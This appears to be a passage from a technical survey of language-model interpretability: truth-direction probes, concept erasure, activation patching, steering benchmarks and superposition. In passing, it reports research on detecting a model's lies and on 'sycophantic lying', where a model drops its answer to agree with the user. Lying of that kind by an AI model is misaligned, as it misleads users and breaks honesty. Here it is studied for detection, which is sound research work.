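Their plots also showed exceptions. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite one. The two directions then became perpendicular and, in later layers, aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model might also represent a close association between two things, such as Beijing and China. This association correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in negations like "Beijing is not in China". Training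 on both statements and their negations should therefore cancel its influence, and doing so did improve transfer.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned this observation into a two-dimensional account. A general direction t_G separates true from false in all statements. A polarity-sensitive direction t_P separates them one way in affirmative statements and the other way in negated ones. With t_G and t_P perpendicular and of length one, the difference between true and false statements is

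g t_G + p t_P for affirmative statements, and g t_G − p t_P for negated ones,

where g and p are the strengths of the two signals. A probe that uses the first difference as its direction separates negated statements by the product of the two, which is g² − p². If g is larger, the probe transfers. If they are equal, it is at chance, and if p is larger, it ranks false negated statements above true ones. The same two numbers thus cover all three stages in Marks and Tegmark's plots.

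*Truth is Universal* reports the two-dimensional pattern in several models from the LLaMA and Gemma families. A detector based on this pattern identified a model's lies in 52 realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. One author conceded in an online discussion that t_G might still be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every change in the data.

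*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds two dimensions, in a different sense. Its classifiers learn one direction for "is true" and another for "is false", and across 16 models the two were not exact opposites. But these classifiers had more than two classes, and a third class can keep the other two directions from being exact opposites even if true and false statements differ along a single line.

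### Dependence on the layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four models and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false negation above every true one. They began to transfer well to negated statements only in the middle layers.

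The strengths of the two signals explain the reversal. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity-sensitive direction weakened. If we take these percentages as p² and g², the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12. The calculation is rough because the two estimated directions need not be perpendicular, but it matches the probe results.

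The two-dimensional picture therefore describes a transitional layer, not a fixed property of the model. A high score on the training task is also a poor way to choose a layer. Layers 5 and 25 look equally good on simple facts, but a detector built at layer 5 would get almost every negation wrong.

### Dependence on the task and the prompt

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require more than recalling a fact. The counting statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities, or involved two countries. The arithmetic statements were equations with one, two or three operations. For both kinds, a linear probe worked only in late layers, if at all. At layer 25, correct and incorrect equations separated well when they had one operation, less well with two, and least with three.

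Probes for simple facts transferred well to negations and to two facts joined by "and", but not to counting. Training on lists of two cities, which is closer to the target task, didn't help much. That probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. A list of two can be checked by comparing two facts, without counting, and its probe worked at layers similar to those for simple facts. Transfer was better in the other direction, from one-operation arithmetic to the three fact-retrieval tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

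The 0.82 shows that some information about correctness was present for lists of five, so an inability to count does not fully explain the poor transfer. A similar inability is harder to rule out for longer equations. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and a model that can't work out a three-step sum before the end of the statement can't represent whether the statement is correct. Harder statements were also longer.

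The same statement can need a different direction if the prompt changes. For the retrieval tasks, placing "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the new probe direction almost perpendicular to the old one. Different wordings of the question led to similar directions, so the shift came from asking the model to judge the statement at all. Probes for two-operation arithmetic transferred poorly to facts without the question but reached an average of 0.96 with it. A truth direction is thus specific to a layer, a kind of statement and a prompt, and a report needs to state all three for anyone else to reuse it.

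### What a below-chance score shows

Cho and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between question-answering benchmarks in models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA and, depending on the model, 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99 there, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction (absolute cosine 0.08).

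An AUROC of 0.18 contains as much information about the label as one of 0.82, since reversing the sign of the direction turns one into the other. If it is too far below 0.5 to be a sampling accident, it shows that the direction tracks something related to the label in both datasets, but with opposite signs. That something cannot be the label alone. The score does not show that the model fails to represent correctness on the new data, as the 0.99 makes clear. (That figure would itself deserve a wording-only floor, because the checks for surface cues that Cho and colleagues describe concern TruthfulQA.)

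It may seem odd that nearly perpendicular directions can disagree so strongly. The ordinary cosine ignores how activations vary. Suppose that two coordinates have a correlation of −0.8. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but an example that scores high on one will usually score low on the other. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a cosine that takes this into account:

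cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Across pairs of truth datasets, it explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly to be expected, because a probe whose scores correlate with those of a good probe must be fairly good too. Still, it means that a small ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes have nothing in common.

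Wording alone can cause a reversal, without any input from the network. Garg's wording-only classifier, trained on "larger than" statements, scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements because the same pairs of numbers now had the opposite label. The published probe for LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.07 on this test, so it may have learned little more than the wording. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, which is about chance but far above the wording-only classifier. Garg compared raw scores because the share of headroom is meaningless when the baseline is well below chance.

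How the label is defined can have the same effect. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements violate the user's expectations and count as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as one would expect if it had partly learned to detect factual truth with the sign reversed.

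Very small datasets can also produce below-chance accuracy when there is no signal. With ten positive and ten negative examples, holding out one example for testing puts its class in the minority of the training data, so a probe that only guesses the majority class will be wrong every time.

An analyst who sees a score of 0.18 on a new task cannot just flip the direction's sign and report 0.82, because choosing the sign requires labels from that task. Without those labels, the detector does worse than random guessing because it flags mostly the wrong examples.

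### Training on several datasets

If a direction fails because it mixes truth with something specific to one dataset, training on several datasets should help, as it did with negations. Cho and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks: SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They compared a probe trained only on TruthfulQA with one trained on three datasets at once, always leaving out the one used for testing. The average AUROCs on the unseen benchmarks were:

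| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The gains are large for the five newer models and small for the GPT-2 family. Cho and colleagues point out that their smaller models are all base models and the larger ones all have instruction tuning, so either size or instruction tuning could explain the difference. The average also leaves out HaluEval, the benchmark where transfer had failed worst. Joint training may have helped mainly by including one dataset that resembles the test set. Training on CommonsenseQA alone and testing on SciQ would show how much of the gain depends on training on varied datasets.

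Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts or ethics, transferred well to the others but poorly to *sycophantic lying*, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

This last result is weaker than it looks, because the training data included every kind of example in the test. Suppose that each kind of truth has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and that statements of each kind vary only along their own direction. The sum of all the directions would then separate true from false statements in every dataset, just as adding up neurons for red circles and red squares gives a working probe for "red". Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. A sum of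 unrelated directions would fail on a kind of statement missing from the training data, so the leave-one-out scores are better evidence for a general direction.

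## Testing whether the network uses the direction

A probe can detect a variable that the rest of the network doesn't use. An activation affects later layers only through their weights, so if those weights cancel a direction, that direction has no effect on the output, however well it separates two classes.

Many such directions exist. Each transformer block contains a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which computes hidden activations, multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the matrix must therefore send at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, to zero. These dimensions form the matrix's *null space*, and the direction found by a probe trained on the hidden activations can lie entirely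 within it.

A sentiment probe may also succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies sentiment, such as the topic of a review. Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by changing an activation along it, running the rest of the network, and comparing the output with the original.

### Adding, removing and swapping

For a direction w of length one, the three common interventions are:

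- **Adding** the direction: x becomes x + αw, where α sets the strength. This is steering.
- **Removing** the projection: x becomes x − (w·x)w, which sets the projection to zero. Using w·(x − μ) instead, where μ is the average activation, sets it to its average.
- **Swapping** the projection between inputs A and B: x_B becomes x_B + (w·x_A − w·x_B)w. Input B now has A's projection along w and keeps everything perpendicular to it.

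To test a sentiment direction, an analyst could add it to the activations and see whether the model produces more positive words, or remove it and see whether the model still continues a glowing review in the same tone. The analyst could also swap projections, inserting the one from a positive review while the model processes a negative review. The inserted value comes from a real input, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the strength of the intervention. Researchers also call swapping *activation patching* or an *interchange intervention*.

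Each test can mislead. Adding a large multiple of w can produce activations that no input would. Removing the component along w may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere, or because normally inactive components take over. Removal may also have an effect merely because it damages the activation.

### What removal leaves behind

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the class means differ by (1, 0) and the Fisher discriminant is (0.78, −0.62). Removing the discriminant direction subtracts 0.78 × (0.78, −0.62) from the difference between the means. This leaves a difference of (0.39, 0.49), which has length 0.62, or 0.47 standard deviations, so a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the mean-difference direction instead leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes.

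*LEACE* (2023) proves that some linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the class means differ. The proof that none can when the means are equal assumes a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on the real examples is at least as high as it would be if each example sat at its class mean. If the means are equal, that would put every example at the same point, where the classifier can only make a constant guess.

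*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't extend to AUROC. Suppose a projection is always 0 in one class, and in the other is −1 for 90% of examples and 9 for the rest. Both classes have a mean of 0, but if we pair one example from each class, the first class has the higher projection in 90% of pairs. Nonlinear probes may also recover a concept when the class means are equal.

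Many transformations make the class means equal. *Least-squares concept erasure*, or LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a yes/no label it simplifies to

r(x) = x − [f·(x − μ) / (f·Δμ)] Δμ, with f = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The vector f points along the Fisher discriminant. The formula therefore uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept is present, and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

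In the example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, μ₁ + 0.8(x₂ − μ₂). With classes of equal size, the average squared change is 0.61. Setting the first coordinate to its average would also make the class means equal, but the average squared change would be 1.25. The two methods give the same result when the activations are centred and whitened, and *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing the mean difference is this special case of LEACE.

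### Erasing parts of speech

An experiment on BERT in *LEACE* shows how much the choice of eraser matters. The erased concept was a word's part of speech, with 18 possible tags. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions. The older method damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Linear probes for part of speech work best in earlier layers, so erasing a concept doesn't necessarily have the most effect at the layer where it is easiest to read.

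A second experiment erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting with word frequencies alone. An analyst who used only the cruder method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

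Even 1.73 may be an overestimate, because LEACE removes everything linear that differs on average between nouns, verbs and the other classes. That could include how common a word is or where it tends to appear in a sentence, and random subspaces don't control for these differences.

Removal can also show that only part of a direction affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes the general truth direction t_G from one layer of a language model, which flips the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the direction flips 6.8%. Removing a different set of 16, which are aligned with the direction and also strongly influence the output, flips 12.1%, compared with 0.7% for random features. So the features that make the direction good for reading truth only partly overlap with those that affect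 the model's behaviour.

### The patching illusion

Swapping may create an activation that no input produces, even though both projections come from real inputs. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can make an unused direction look important.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the network's output equals the second. The first coordinate is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, but it is *disconnected*, meaning that later layers don't use it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is 0 for every review, so the output is too.

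Suppose we now swap along the diagonal, w = (0.71, 0.71). The positive review (1, 0) has a projection of 0.71 and the negative review (−1, 0) has −0.71. The difference of 1.41 times w is (1, 1), and adding this to the negative review's activation gives (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 even though the reviews differ only in the first coordinate, which is disconnected from the output. The swap turned that difference into a change in the second coordinate, which the network normally leaves at zero. The rise is therefore not evidence that the network normally uses this direction to detect sentiment.

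The table gives the output for the negative review after each intervention, with a strength of 1 for adding.

| Direction | Separates the reviews? | Adding | Removing | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

The network never uses sentiment, yet the diagonal passes every test, including removal. Two further checks reveal the false positive. Swapping the whole activation turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Deleting the disconnected part of the diagonal leaves (0, 1), and swapping along that direction also leaves the output unchanged.

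Makelov and colleagues applied both checks to GPT-2 Small. The task was to predict the recipient's name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. Earlier research had found that the model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name, the giver's, came first or second. Makelov and colleagues looked for this position signal with *distributed alignment search*, which finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of swapping. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which the earlier research had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after that layer.

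The effects below are percentages of the model's original preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the diagonal in the example, but the residual stream direction does not. Every part of the residual stream is connected to something later, so for the residual stream column they deleted the part that three attention heads known to copy the name do not read. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that training the MLP contributed little to the effect.

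Changing a fact gave a similar result. In GPT-2 XL, swapping activations along a learned MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also showed that such a swap is nearly equivalent to slightly editing the layer's weights. Editing a layer can therefore change a fact that the layer doesn't store.

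Their remedy is to search in the residual stream, because everything the network has computed at a token passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the direction. They also recommend evidence beyond the final output, such as which components write to the direction and which read it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the swaps reveal real facts about distributed representations, and that the test for illusions can reject a good direction.

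They demonstrate this on a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third, which equals x. The third activation carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. Deleting its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with that vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

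That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. If the vector is rescaled to length one, as the formula for swapping requires, it keeps the whole effect, but so does the diagonal of the first two coordinates, the supposed illusion. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40%, twice as much as the good direction. The test fails in this network with or without rescaling because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix uses 768 directions. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between good and bad directions artificial in the toy network, since rotating its hidden coordinates exchanges the two. Their case for real models depends on treating an MLP or an attention head as a meaningful unit.

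In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if changing it removes half of the model's preference, even if the answer rarely changes. The objection to the fact-changing experiment seems stronger. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may only produce one particular answer.

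When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, swapping succeeded 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups agree on where the position signal is. They disagree on whether the MLP contains real pathways whose effects normally cancel out, or only directions that a search can always find because of linear algebra. The second reading is the safer default for an analyst studying what a network does with ordinary inputs.

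### How reliably steering works

Steering effects vary a lot between inputs, which an average does not show. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat along mean differences on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter account of this research, reports that every type of training prompt gave a positive average effect, but 29–43% of the individual answers moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. On the six least steerable sets, about half of the answers moved the wrong way.

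Two properties of the training activations predict which behaviours will be steerable. The first is how closely the differences between positive and negative examples agree in direction. Suppose that these differences all have length one and an average pairwise cosine of 0.04. With many examples, their mean has a length of only 0.2, and a typical difference has a cosine of 0.2 with it. Steering along the mean then moves an activation mostly perpendicular to that example's own difference. The second is how far apart the two classes are along the steering direction, measured by d′.

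Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single linear direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The evidence is correlational, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability in several model families, after controlling for major confounders. Braun obtained clearly different directions from different prompt types, and they steered about equally well, so a direction that steers a behaviour successfully may not be the model's only direction for it.

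A direction can separate examples of a concept well and still fail to steer the network. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering has no effect when a concept is present at a layer but not aligned with the output. A score for this alignment predicted the strongest steering effect across 24 families of concepts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that examples of a concept score high along some directions in the outputs of attention heads, but adding such a direction suppresses the concept and subtracting it promotes the concept.

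Stronger steering only partly solves the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always had an effect, but often made the text incoherent or off topic.

### AxBench

Steering should also be compared with simply asking the model for what one wants. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The methods could learn each concept from 144 short texts, half of which expressed it.

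The detection test asks whether a method can recognise the concept in new texts. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Half of the instructions served to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result. Averages over both models were:

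| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe is nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer the network, which is an extreme case of the gap between the best probe and the best steering direction. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on the detection task, so the task has a high floor in Garg's sense.

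With ReFT-r1, a single direction can do much better than the mean difference. The method trains the direction to make the desired responses more probable, so training uses information about the output directly. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at one of the two layers tested, close to the 0.698 for prompting. On the larger model, the score for prompting rose to about 1.07, and ReFT-r1 fell further behind.

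Sparse autoencoders may have done badly because of how the benchmark chose their features. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic labels, which describe the inputs that activate a feature and are often single words. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, but not both. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' steering score. At one layer of the larger Gemma model, the autoencoders then scored highest among the methods that intervene on activations, and at the other layer they reached 91% of the best score.

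Results from late 2026 narrow the gap with fine-tuning further. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a small trained module called a shift adapter scored 0.867 for steering on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and LoRA scored 0.914. LoRA had scored about 0.64 on that model in the original study, so scores are comparable within each study but not between them. Raising the adapter's learning rate improved its steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but made it a worse probe, lowering its detection AUROC from 0.607 to 0.571.

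*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures side effects only on instruction following and fluency. A method could score well and still make the model worse at arithmetic, for example.

### Concepts that only look unsteerable

When steering fails, the model may still use another direction that the probe missed. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) therefore tests probes on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had already found directions that change the model's answer on this task, so a steering failure there means the probe missed them.

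*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* found the same problem on a much larger scale, across 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. To extract a direction, the researchers compared prompts with and without an opening instruction, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply, and the researchers could take the activations from any of them.

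The share of concepts that could be steered depended heavily on which token the directions came from. With directions from the first of the four tokens, 74.5% of fears were steerable, compared with between 9% and 12% for the other three. Moods showed the opposite pattern, with 72.5% steerable using the first token and 99% using the third. Someone who used only the third token, as earlier work did, would have concluded that the model can be steered towards nearly every mood but hardly any fear. These figures come from Recursive Feature Machines, but mean differences and ordinary regressions showed a similar trend.

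The proposed solution uses *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on earlier ones. At each layer, the method takes activations from whichever of the four tokens attends most to the added instruction. This alone raised the share of steerable concepts from 49% to 78%. Replacing each example's yes/no label with the amount of attention from its token to the instruction, and steering only at layers where that attention was significantly high, raised the share to about 95%.

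Prompting can already evoke all 512 concepts, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that prompting cannot evoke. Most of the apparent failures on these 512 came from the extraction method, so a single failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model has no usable direction for a concept that prompting can evoke.

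## When many features share the same dimensions

When a layer represents features in superposition, even a projection along the correct direction picks up interference from overlapping features. The amount of interference depends mostly on how many features are active at once, and much less on how many the layer can represent.

### How much noise the overlap adds

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and n features, and each active feature adds its own unit vector to the activation. The vectors f₁, f₂, … point in random directions. To read feature 1, an analyst projects the activation x onto f₁. If k other features are active at strength 1, the result is

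f₁·x = s₁ + Σⱼ f₁·fⱼ,

where s₁ is 1 if feature 1 is active and 0 if not, and the sum runs over the k others. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so for a random vector each averages 1/d. Taking f₁ as one of the axes shows that (f₁·fⱼ)² also averages 1/d. The overlaps are independent and as often negative as positive, so their sum has variance k/d and a typical size of √(k/d).

The table gives the consequences for d = 1,000 when the analyst counts feature 1 as active if the projection exceeds 0.5. The last column is for the same test applied to each of 100,000 features.

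| Other active features, k | Noise, √(k/d) | False positive rate | AUROC | False positives among 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00003% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1.3% | 0.999 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 5.7% | 0.99 | 5,700 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.92 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 31% | 0.76 | 31,000 |

When 250 features are active, the test detects about 210 of them but also flags 16,000 inactive ones, so only 1.3% of its positives are correct, even though its AUROC of 0.92 would look respectable for a probe. Raising the threshold to 2.13 would leave about one false positive per activation, but the test would then detect only 3 of the 250.

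The false positive rate is always below e^(−d/8k), so the expected number of false positives stays below one as long as k is less than d/(8 ln n). For 1,000 dimensions, that allows about 11 active features out of 100,000, or 9 out of a million. A layer can therefore have a very large number of readable features if very few are active together, but single projections are unreliable when hundreds are active, however well the features are labelled.

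Real features have unequal strengths, and a feature of strength 3 adds as much variance as nine features of strength 1. Training can also find better directions than random ones, for instance by making features that often occur together nearly perpendicular. For any particular model, the formula is only a rough guide to scale.

Correcting for covariance doesn't help much here. The Fisher discriminant worked well in the earlier examples because the noise was concentrated in a few directions that the analyst could subtract. Interference from thousands of random directions is almost equally strong in every direction, so the covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. The Fisher discriminant is therefore nearly the same as the mean difference, and both are close to f₁.

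Interference also does little to stop an analyst from finding f₁. If the other features are unrelated to the label, their contributions average out over many labelled examples, though not within a single activation. An analyst can therefore know a direction very accurately and still be unable to tell whether the feature is active on a given token.

### Why a list of d directions is too short

Superposition can remove the differences in variance that PCA needs. Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

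f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the three features are independent and active equally often, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane. Any two perpendicular directions are then valid principal components, and no such pair contains all three features.

With 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the variances along the principal components all lie between about 0.8 and 1.2 times their average. PCA still returns an ordered list, but the order reflects accidental overlaps between the features. Variances in real layers differ far more, because some features are stronger, more frequent or correlated with others. A large principal component may reflect one dominant feature or hundreds of weak ones that tend to occur together.

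More basically, a method that returns at most d directions cannot list n features if n is larger than d. This applies to PCA, independent component analysis and the eigenvectors of the AGOP. In the example, a full list of 1,000 directions would cover at most 1% of the features.

Interference also weakens the non-Gaussian signal that projection pursuit searches for. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 10,000 by itself. With 100,000 such features in 1,000 dimensions, about ten are active at a time, and the excess kurtosis along any one feature's direction falls to about 1.3, compared with about 0.3 along a random direction in the same layer. If 250 features are active at a time, these values are 0.05 and 0.01, and a search would need an enormous sample to detect such a small difference.

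### The toy models

The argument that networks use superposition comes largely from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values s through a narrow layer and reconstruct it on the other side. The networks compute

x = Ws and ŝ = max(0, Wᵀx + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of constants. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is fᵢ·fⱼ, so the diagonal entries of this matrix are the signals and the others are the interference.

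Replacing negative numbers with zero makes sharing worthwhile. With the three vectors 120 degrees apart, a single active feature gives a reading of 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on the other two, and the negative readings become zero. Three features therefore fit in two dimensions without error if only one is active at a time. If two are active, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and all three readings are zero.

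In one experiment, each network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, perpendicular to each other, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature was zero 80% of the time), it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners overlap by 0.31. Adding a constant of −0.31 removes that interference when only one feature is active, but also reduces the correct reading to 0.69.

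The change from dropping a feature to storing it in superposition is abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to a phase change. They also found features arranged in triangles and tetrahedrons, and showed that a network can perform at least some computations on features in superposition. But they warned that it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks. Their experiments began with a known list of independent, sparse features. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which makes it hard to test whether the model has more features than dimensions.

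### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

A sparse autoencoder gives an analyst a list of more than d directions and a rule for deciding which are active. With m dictionary directions D₁, …, D_m of length one, it rewrites an activation as

x̂ = a₁D₁ + … + a_mD_m, with aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Training adjusts the dictionary, the reading directions eᵢ, and the constants bᵢ to minimize the squared error plus a penalty λ(a₁ + … + a_m).

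The penalty is necessary because an activation has infinitely many exact decompositions once the dictionary has more directions than dimensions. The three vectors in the plane add up to zero, so f₁ also equals 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃. The coefficients in the second version add up to 4 instead of 1, so the penalty is smaller for the version with one active feature.

Each aᵢ is a projection followed by a threshold, so it is a single-index function of the activation. The noise of √(k/d) therefore affects autoencoders as much as it affects probes. Slower methods can do better, for example by subtracting the strongest identified feature before searching for the next.

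The penalty can also merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a layer represents red by (1, 0) and triangles by (0, 1), and most of the red things in the data are triangles. A red triangle has the activation (1, 1). Describing it with the two separate features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while using a single "red triangle" direction, (0.71, 0.71), adds only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours learning the combination, even if later layers only use colour and shape separately.

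Autoencoders also leave out part of the activation, and a common score makes this omission look smaller than it is. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2, rises to 3 when the autoencoder's output replaces the activation, and rises to 13 when zeros replace it. The autoencoder scores 91% because it recovers 10 of the 11 points of error that zeros add, yet an increase from 2 to 3 can undo most of a model's training. OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million directions, and inserting it made the model predict only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computation.

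Even a perfect dictionary would leave the network's weights hard to interpret. Suppose one feature adds the vector u to the residual stream and a later feature reads along r. The overlap r·u acts like a weight connecting the two, although no single parameter contains it. In 1,000 dimensions, two unrelated features typically overlap by 0.03, and among 100,000 unrelated features the largest overlap with r will be about 0.14.

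Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the same research team had found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. So a large overlap between two directions is poor evidence that the network connects them. It is much better to show that both features are active on the same tokens and that changing one affects the other.

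### Features that do not form a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders assume more than that features can be read linearly from activations. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, separates three claims: each feature is a single number, projecting the activation onto a direction approximately recovers this number, and the activation is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its number. The third claim does not follow from the other two.

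In Bushnaq's counterexample, a model represents 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, in one 50-dimensional space. Each animal's direction is a combination of the attribute directions. Some of the model's circuits, the small computations within it, read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read the attribute directions to deal with fur allergies or the size of houses.

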